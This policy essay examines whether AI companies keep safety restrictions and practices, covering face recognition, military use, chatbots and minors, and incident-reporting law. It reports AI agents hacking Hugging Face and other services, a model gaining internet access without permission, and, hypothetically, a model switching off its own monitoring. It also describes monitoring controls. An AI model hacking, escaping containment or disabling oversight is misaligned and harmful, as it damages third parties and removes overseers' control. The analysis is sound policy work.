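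In November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Nolan, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a delay in training, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release.

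Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the old pledge could have required. OpenAI had also paused some of its training that summer, so Anthropic was not entirely alone. But the delay works the way the old promise did, in that the company waits until it considers its safeguards good enough. A practice can evidently continue without the promise, as long as the people in charge still want it.

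Anthropic may have had several reasons to want a delay. Amodei said the decision was proactive and not a response to an incident. The company's shares had begun trading only that month, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the first day of trading, and a coalition had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading can't show why investors bought, but the rise gives little support to the idea that any delay must be commercially disastrous.

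### Weaker motives, higher costs or better knowledge?

The companies may have weakened their promises because their motives for making them, such as federal pressure, had weakened. The loss of federal pressure can't explain why Anthropic widened its exception for competitors, because it did so in October 2024, before the election that changed the administration. Weaker pressure may have contributed to the revisions at OpenAI and xAI, which came after January 2025. But competition was also intense that year, and neither company's revised text shows how much each factor contributed.

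A more consistent pattern is that companies changed rules that were about to become inconvenient. Anthropic's own log contains three examples, and Stelling and colleagues report one at xAI.

| Rule | What made it inconvenient | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test models every three months | It missed the deadline by three days in 2024 | It lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024 |
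| Anthropic: protect weights from theft by insiders | It was about to apply this security standard in May 2025 | It excluded sophisticated insiders that same month |
| xAI: thresholds for skill at cyberattacks in its draft framework | Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them | It published a final version without them in August 2025 |
| Anthropic: extra safety case for AI able to replace a junior researcher | On 10 February 2026 it said ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" | It removed the threshold on 24 February 2026 |

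These changes could have happened even if no motive weakened. A rule about future models places almost no burden on a company while those models are far away, and the company gets some credit for it immediately. The burden grows when a model comes close to the threshold. In the keep-or-drop condition, the running cost then jumps, while the value of the motives may stay the same.

A company often learns whether a rule makes sense just as the rule becomes burdensome, so we can't tell from timing alone whether the burden or the new knowledge led to a revision. Anthropic had a technical reason for the longer test interval, and when it removed the research threshold, it was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which addressed some of the same concerns. But if new knowledge were the main cause, we would expect revisions to tighten burdensome rules about as often as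 they relaxed them. Some rules did become stricter. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons. But most of the later additions, such as the trust's new powers, concerned reporting and oversight, which are relatively easy to carry out.

One important exception came in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold for them. It treated that uncertainty as a reason for caution and accepted the burden. In February 2026 it cited the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to give up the pledge, because ambiguous results would not persuade other companies or governments to join in. Uncertainty led to that decision only in combination with the belief that acting alone would be too burdensome, so the burden mattered more than the uncertainty.

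Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge complicates the idea that practices adopted for near-term reasons are the fragile ones. The pledge was meant to prevent catastrophe, and the company's leaders show no sign of having stopped worrying about that. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the risks called for even more prudence than the company had shown. Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons were also meant to prevent catastrophe, and the company kept them, so a difference in motive can't explain why the filters lasted and the pledge didn't. By February 2026 the filters had been running for nine months, at a cost the company considered reasonable, while the pledge concerned safeguards that did not yet exist and that Anthropic doubted it could build alone.

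Concern about catastrophe may even have made the pledge easier to drop. A company that fears a catastrophe can conclude that the world is safer if it stays in the lead, and so it should give up a promise that might make it stop. A company that tests its models only because it fears a lawsuit can't justify dropping the tests this way, because pointing out that its competitors are worse gives it no legal protection.

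## What happened to restrictions adopted after a scandal, a lawsuit or an accident?

Deployment restrictions are easier for outsiders to track than evaluations, because customers can usually find out what a company will sell them. Many were adopted after a particular scandal, lawsuit or accident, so the original motive is fairly clear. The best-known restrictions concern face recognition, military work, chatbots for minors and, since the summer of 2026, OpenAI's most capable models. Reversals attract more press coverage than restrictions that stay in place, so the well-known cases probably make restrictions look less durable than they are.

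### Face recognition after the protests of 2020

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against racist policing spread across the United States. Researchers had shown that several companies' face-analysis software made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men, and civil liberties groups had campaigned against selling such software to the police. Between 8 and 11 June, three companies set limits on face recognition. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred the police from using its service, Rekognition, for a year, saying this might give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed its use.

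The protests died down and Congress passed no such law, but Amazon and Microsoft kept their bans. Amazon extended its one-year ban indefinitely in May 2021. Microsoft wrote its ban into the terms of its face-recognition service, and in 2024 it added a similar ban to the terms of the service through which it sells OpenAI's models.

Keeping these limits cost little. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, paid about $7 a month for its searches. If Amazon had lifted the ban, it would have gained a small market and faced renewed criticism. The police could still buy face recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, so the ban could last for years without much limiting their use of it.

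Amazon's ban is also narrower than its announcement suggested. Its service terms forbid police departments to use Rekognition's face-comparison feature in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing people. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons and nudity. The terms don't obviously forbid this. Amazon kept developing facial recognition for other uses, and in 2025 its Ring doorbells began to offer a feature that recognizes familiar visitors.

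IBM's limit on face recognition did not last once a large contract became available. The Verge reported in August 2023 that IBM had agreed to build a £54.7 million biometrics system for the British Home Office that would match faces as well as fingerprints for the police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the system was not for mass surveillance and was consistent with its promise, which had covered only "general-purpose" face recognition. The wording allows that reading, but few people who heard the promise in 2020, when the issue was policing, would have expected IBM to be building face matching for a police system three years later.

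Meta's restriction came later and under more legal pressure. In November 2021 the company shut down the system that recognized people in Facebook photos and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion users. It cited public concern and unclear rules. Earlier that year a judge had approved a $650 million settlement with Facebook users in Illinois, where companies need people's consent to collect such data. Documents leaked by a former employee had also just caused a scandal over other harms.

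Just under three years later, in October 2024, Meta began testing face recognition again, to catch fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. This was only a partial reversal, because Meta's 2021 announcement had named identity checks and fraud prevention as uses it still valued. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was working on a much broader use, smart glasses that could identify the people a wearer looked at. An internal document proposed launching the feature when the groups most likely to object would be busy with other concerns.

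Companies rarely leave such direct evidence that they expect less criticism and see this as a reason to act. The document fits the keep-or-drop condition well, since a company has less to lose from removing a restriction when its critics are weaker. But the document concerned a planned product and doesn't show why Meta had resumed face recognition in 2024.

Companies still feared lawsuits at that point. Texas had won a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta over face data in July 2024. When the tests began three months later, Meta left out Texas and Illinois, along with Britain and the European Union. Amazon likewise didn't offer its doorbell feature in Texas or Illinois. The product and the public mood were much the same across state borders, so the law is the most likely reason for the difference. These exclusions are some of the clearest evidence in this history that a particular motive keeps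 a restriction in place. They also suggest that the effect can be narrow, because both companies went ahead where the legal risk was lower.

### Weapons and surveillance

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone video in a program called Project Maven. Thousands signed a letter of protest and some resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. These listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

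Google removed the list in February 2025, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together, including on national security.

By then the employees who had forced the pledge had lost much of their influence. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The pledge had also become more expensive to keep. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, and AI was becoming more useful to armies. Employee pressure weakened and the cost of the pledge rose over the same few years, so we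 can't tell which mattered more. Executives may also have sincerely changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The policy change's effect on Google's work is harder to establish, because the pledge would have mattered most for contracts that outsiders seldom hear about. The 2018 principles had explicitly allowed other military work, and Google sold cloud services to the military while the pledge was in force. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. The old principles would probably have allowed this if staff used the platform for office work.

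OpenAI gave up its own ban on military use with less resistance. Until January 2024, its usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" applications. OpenAI then removed the phrase in a rewrite that it said made the rules clearer, and The Intercept noticed the change. OpenAI said it still prohibited people from using its tools to develop weapons or hurt others, but wanted to allow some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defenses against drones.

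No scandal seems to have prompted OpenAI's ban on military use, and OpenAI's employees had no protest behind them, like the one at Google, to make them feel they had won it. Few people defend such a precaution when a customer appears. Google's pledge may have lasted longer partly because employees remembered the fight over it, but Google also adopted its pledge years before the military market for AI became so large.

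By contrast, Anthropic kept two limits on military use of Claude when it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It threatened to end the contract and to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

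On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted the wording about all lawful purposes but said its agreement had similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

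The contract was small for a company whose revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year. The designation was much more dangerous, because it could have driven away any customer that also worked for the Pentagon. Anthropic therefore kept a restriction after doing so had suddenly become riskier for its business. Under the simple keep-or-drop condition, we would expect this only if the company's motives were very strong.

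Anthropic may have held out from conviction, but it also had other reasons. Its employees would probably have objected if it had given in, and hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting its position. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Anthropic could not have counted on this, but a company that markets itself as careful had reason to expect some public sympathy.

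Two days before the refusal, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. The same leaders made both decisions, so their general attitude to promises can't explain why they gave up the pledge but accepted heavy losses to keep the military limits. Unlike the pledge, the limits were already in a contract, required almost no resources to carry out, and were simple enough that the public would see at once if the company gave way. A restriction with these features is probably easier to defend.

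The dispute made the limits harder to keep, though, without weakening Anthropic's reasons for them. It is good evidence that a company can resist strong pressure for a time, but it doesn't show whether the limits would survive a change of leadership, or years in which the public paid no attention and competitors took the contracts.

### Chatbots and minors

Character.AI ran a service where people talked to invented characters. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company, and it announced new protections for minors the same day. In December, after two families in Texas also sued, it introduced a separate model for teenagers, meant to avoid romantic and other sensitive subjects. More lawsuits followed, and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into chatbot companies. In late November 2025 Character.AI barred anyone under 18 from open-ended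 conversations with its characters.

The restriction became stricter over 13 months as legal pressure grew. It also became more expensive, though the company said minors made up less than 10% of its users. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits. That removed some of the claims that had prompted the restriction, but the company could still face new ones if minors came back.

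Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bankruptcy can quickly change a company's motives, because managers who had been protecting a brand must now raise money for creditors, and users' private conversations may be among the few things they have to sell. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of those conversations. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said that the service would continue and that the buyer would receive users' data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

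Excluding minors' accounts from the sale goes further than the ban on open-ended chat, because minors who already had accounts lose them altogether. It also protects the buyer, who would otherwise have taken on the data most likely to cause legal trouble. But it doesn't stop a 15-year-old from opening a new account with a false age. Preventing that depends on whether the new owner keeps the ban and keeps paying for age checks.

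The sale may separate the restriction from the lawsuits behind it. American bankruptcy courts often let a buyer acquire a company's assets free of earlier claims, so the families' remaining claims could stay with what is left of the old company. The buyer would still be liable for harm it caused itself, and it knows that 42 attorneys general are watching. But it has bought a service once valued at more than $1 billion for a small fraction of that, and it will want more users. If the service still excludes minors after a year or two without much press attention, that will be fairly good evidence that the restriction can outlast the reasons for it, since the original owner, its reputation and many of the original lawsuits will be gone.

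OpenAI relaxed a restriction much sooner. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. In September OpenAI introduced parental controls and said it would build a system to estimate users' ages. It also said that ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even as part of a story.

On 14 October, seven weeks after the lawsuit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems, and that OpenAI now had better tools and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases." Altman also promised that verified adults could have erotic conversations from December. OpenAI postponed this, and the Financial Times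 reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

The motive had clearly not weakened in those seven weeks. OpenAI estimated that month that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million people. Seven more lawsuits followed in early November. The better explanation is that the restriction annoyed a very large number of paying customers. OpenAI could also cite new test results, in which an updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations, though OpenAI had designed and scored the test itself. If those results are right, the company may have replaced a crude restriction with a more accurate one, which would count as persistence.

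The rules for teenagers went in the opposite direction. In January 2026 OpenAI began using its age-estimation system, which applies the stricter rules to accounts that probably belong to minors. This let the company loosen the restriction for adults, where it reduced sales the most, and keep it for teenagers, where the legal risk and public anger were greatest. One would expect this from a company that weighs each part of a practice separately. It may also be the right policy, because adults have a stronger claim to choose for themselves. However, an age check does not protect adults in a mental health crisis.

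### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face and four other services, and in September another of its models gained limited internet access without permission. OpenAI paused some of its training each time, and it also introduced controls that were meant to stay.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Smaller training runs and work on products continued. When OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many projects involving its unreleased Astra model were waiting for more secure systems.

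OpenAI had separately restricted work on Astra after tests suggested a "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra a few days earlier, about a month after restricting the work.

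The September pause was even shorter. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* dates the incident to 20 September, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

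Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so its customers still had a recent model to use. The announcement also came at a useful moment. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, while their industry was under pressure to answer for how people could abuse its models. The model's faults may have been reason enough to withhold it, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI acted for show. But we can't infer from this decision what the company would do with a similar model when nobody was paying attention.

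#### What ended and what stayed

OpenAI ended the pauses once it was satisfied with its new safeguards, as it had always said it would. A pause can serve its purpose in two weeks if the company uses the time to fix the problem, so ending these pauses was not erosion. Persistence depends on whether the repairs last and whether the company would pause again.

The lasting change with the highest overhead is automated monitoring, in which AI systems check what other models are doing. Before July, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered most dangerous. By 18 August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. OpenAI put the overhead of this monitoring at roughly 20%. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

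OpenAI has also separated its training systems from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that announcement, adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The internet ban was therefore still in place seven weeks after training resumed.

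Another change was still partly a plan. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. But it called full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them. Until OpenAI adopts a definite rule, no one can measure whether it lasts.

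OpenAI also continued to restrict who could use some of its models. In June, the Trump administration asked it to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In November, OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small number of approved customers because of concern about misuse, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). A limit adopted at the government's request may not last if officials lose interest, so it would help to know whether such a request or concern about misuse mattered more for GPT-6 Cyber.

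Pauses and permanent controls such as monitoring are likely to fail in different ways. Someone has to decide on each new pause, usually when a release is near and the delay would hurt most. Monitoring continues unless someone reduces it, but it uses computing power every day, while a pause uses nothing once it is over. If OpenAI doubles the amount of work it monitors, the computing power needed doubles too, unless the monitoring becomes more efficient. Managers looking for spare computing power will notice that use every quarter.

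#### Why this is not yet a test

By early December 2026, almost all the reasons OpenAI had in July for the new controls still applied, and some had become stronger, so nobody could yet tell whether the controls would last without them.

Altman said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," and some OpenAI researchers signed a public petition to slow down AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By September, employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an August article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta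 disclosed incidents of their own, so the subject stayed in the news.

The September incident then renewed the original motive before it had weakened. In October, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The same week, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. A company in this position would have good reason to keep its new controls even if it cared only about its reputation.

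OpenAI may also have had a financial reason for caution. Siddiqui reports that the company was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training can free some of that power for customers, so it may have cost less then than it would in a month with less demand. No public evidence shows that this influenced the decision, and OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays." Forlini reports that experts estimate the computing cost of investigating the July incident alone at $4 million to $15 million.

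OpenAI told reporters in August that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and that its models' growing abilities had made them necessary. If more capable models are the real reason, OpenAI will probably keep the monitoring at least as thorough as models improve, even after the public has forgotten the incident. If the scandal was the main reason, OpenAI will probably make exceptions, monitor fewer runs or allow some training back onto the internet once attention moves elsewhere. A drop in the 20% overhead wouldn't by itself show which reason was the main one, because better software could reduce it without making the monitoring worse.

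The first pause also has some bearing on the pattern of companies changing rules as they became inconvenient. Forlini reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pause development if a model reached the Critical threshold. A model reached it, and OpenAI paused some work at considerable expense. That counts against the idea that companies always rewrite such a rule before they have to follow it. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was already rewriting the framework. OpenAI also had strong reasons to pause that summer whatever its rules required.

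Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI has also said it will support international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Acting alone is easier when competitors have also had embarrassing incidents and may slow down themselves. It would be harder if a rival had no such incidents and took OpenAI's customers during a pause.

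Several academics welcomed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but didn't want to depend on more decisions like it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight, saying the choice should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more skeptical, saying "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see." That judgment seems too harsh for 2026, because OpenAI's monitoring and internet ban are real changes if the company's account is accurate.

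### How long the restrictions lasted

In these cases, whether a restriction lasted depended at least as much on what it cost the company as on whether the scandal behind it had faded. Long after the protests ended, Amazon and Microsoft kept limits that lost them little business. OpenAI relaxed its mental-health restrictions for adults while the number of lawsuits was still rising. Neither Google's pledge nor IBM's promise held after a valuable government market opened, though in Google's case staff pressure had also weakened.

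The table shows the time from each restriction's adoption to its first clear change. For restrictions that had not clearly changed, it shows how long they are known to have lasted.

| Restriction | Motive at adoption | Change in motive or cost | Fate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM: no general-purpose face recognition (2020) | Protests against racist policing | Protests faded; a £54.7 million contract became available | Narrowed by interpretation | About 3 years |
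| Amazon: no police use of Rekognition (2020) | The same protests; time for Congress to act | Protests faded; Congress passed no law | Extended indefinitely, with narrow terms | At least 3 years |
| Microsoft: no face recognition for US police (2020) | The same protests; lack of a national law | Protests faded; still no national law | Kept and extended to another service | At least 3 years |
| Meta: end of face recognition on Facebook (2021) | Lawsuits, public concern, unclear rules | Critics seemed weaker; legal risk remained in some places | Partly reversed | 2 years 11 months |
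| Google: no AI for weapons (2018) | Staff protest | Staff lost influence; military market grew | Dropped | 6 years 8 months |
| OpenAI: no military use | Apparently precaution | Government work became attractive | Narrowed in January 2024 | Start date unclear |
| Anthropic: limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Conviction, probably also reputation | Motive still strong; government penalties raised the cost | Kept when challenged in February 2026 | At least 7 months from the contract |
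| Character.AI: limits for minors (2024) | Lawsuits over harm to minors | Some suits settled; company bankrupt and sold | Tightened in 2025; minors' accounts left out of the sale; future rules unknown | 13 months to the ban on open chat |
| OpenAI: mental-health restrictions (2025) | A lawsuit and concern for users | Motive still strong; many adults disliked the limits | Loosening announced for adults, tightened for teenagers | 7 weeks from the lawsuit |
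| OpenAI: training pauses (2026) | Security incidents | Motive still strong; new safeguards in place | Ended as planned, though the largest run stayed on hold longer | 2 weeks in summer; under 2 weeks in September |
| OpenAI: monitoring and offline training (2026) | Security incidents and more capable models | Motive still strong | Both introduced as lasting controls; too early to judge | Less than 5 months |

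## Does a legal duty make incident reporting last?

A company that reports a safety incident faces most of the resulting embarrassment, lawsuits and questions from regulators itself. The benefit goes mainly to the public and to other companies, which can avoid the same mistake. An evaluation is more directly useful to the company running it, because the company can fix a flaw before release and avoid those problems. Incident reporting is therefore probably the safety practice most likely to weaken when a company's motives change. Once press interest fades, a company gains less from looking candid, but a plaintiff can still use its report in court.

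OpenAI faced serious legal consequences after it disclosed the Hugging Face hack. California's reporting law did not cover the hack, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November, the state sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

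OpenAI might have fared worse by staying silent, because Hugging Face could have traced the hack to OpenAI and publicized it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, when neither would be the only company embarrassed. An incident with no outside victim is easier to hide. If a model switches off its own monitoring during a test and staff catch it, outsiders will learn of it only if someone at the company tells them.

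### How aviation made reporting worthwhile

On 1 December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

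In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting pilots to report such near misses. Many hesitated because the agency could suspend their licenses. In April 1976 NASA, which could not punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. The program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has run ever since and has received about two million reports. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details, alert the authorities to urgent hazards, and put many of the reports in a database that anyone can search.

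Pilots also benefit from reporting, because the FAA normally waives the fine or suspension for breaking a rule if the pilot filed a report within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years. The waiver covers only unintentional violations, and it doesn't apply to crimes or accidents.

Every pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a new, personal reason to report it, so this arrangement doesn't depend on anyone remembering the crash of 1974. Most of the AI restrictions that followed a scandal had no recurring motive of this kind, so their original motive could only weaken until the next scandal. Aviation's experience suggests that even a selfish, near-term motive can support a practice for fifty years if it keeps recurring. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the reports, since a pilot who mainly wants the waiver may write as little as possible.

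The same protection would be harder to give AI companies. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so deleting a company's name from a report about agents that hacked a well-known website would hardly hide which company it was. An AI engineer who reports a problem is more likely to fear their employer than the regulator, so a ban on retaliation can help where a waiver of government penalties doesn't.

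### What AI companies must now report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

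The Hugging Face hack apparently killed and injured nobody, so only the provision on deception had much chance of covering it. The state decided that the hack did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The bill was once stricter. Legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, as an analysis by the California State Assembly shows. Another Assembly analysis describes a draft with annual outside audits from 2030, which the final law lacks. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

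Aviation's reporting system mostly collects near misses, while investigators handle accidents. California's law mostly covers incidents in which someone has been hurt, which the press would probably find out about anyway. It therefore does least to reveal the incidents that a company could most easily keep quiet.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shares some key definitions with the Californian law but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A hack like the one in July might well fall outside the New York law too.

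The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. This duty includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so it comes closest to covering the Hugging Face hack. But it applies to models on the European market, and OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
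|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Broadly similar | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches; disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
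| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who sees the report | State officials, who may pass it to the federal government | State officials | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors could check whether a company reports the incidents it finds, but only if they had access to its internal incident records. Neither California nor New York requires such a check. If the auditors only confirmed that a company has a reporting procedure, they might achieve as little as the certifiers of chemical companies did.

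#### Why the fine matters less than discovery

A fine of $1 million is small for these companies. In California it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lawsuits and lost trust. If the company hides the incident and is found out, it pays the same $20 million, another $30 million for the cover-up and a $1 million fine, or $51 million in total. With a 30% chance of discovery, hiding the incident costs $15.3 million on average, which is less than reporting it. Raising the fine to $10 million increases that average to only $18 million, so hiding is still cheaper. Keeping the original fine but raising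 the chance of discovery to 50% increases the average to $25.5 million, which makes reporting cheaper.

In that example, the possibility that employees will speak up encourages reporting more than the fine does. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against staff who work on these risks and disclose a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. It also requires large developers to let these staff raise concerns anonymously within the company. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from these protections.

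Confidentiality also encourages reporting, because it lowers the cost of filing. If a report that only officials see would cost the company 10 instead of 20, it is worth filing even with a 30% chance of discovery. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and so does New York (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). But while NASA shares what it learns with every pilot, California's law provides for passing reports only to other parts of government, so a rival developer may never hear about a flaw that its own models share. States may not learn much from one another either. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that they exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

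Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether reporting is lasting. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the official page for submitting reports, doesn't say how many the state has received. The law doesn't require anonymized summaries until January 2027. Even then, a falling number could mean that companies were having fewer incidents or admitting to fewer. It would be better to measure what share of the incidents revealed in other ways, such as by a victim or a leak, the company had already reported. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

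### A minimum or a ceiling?

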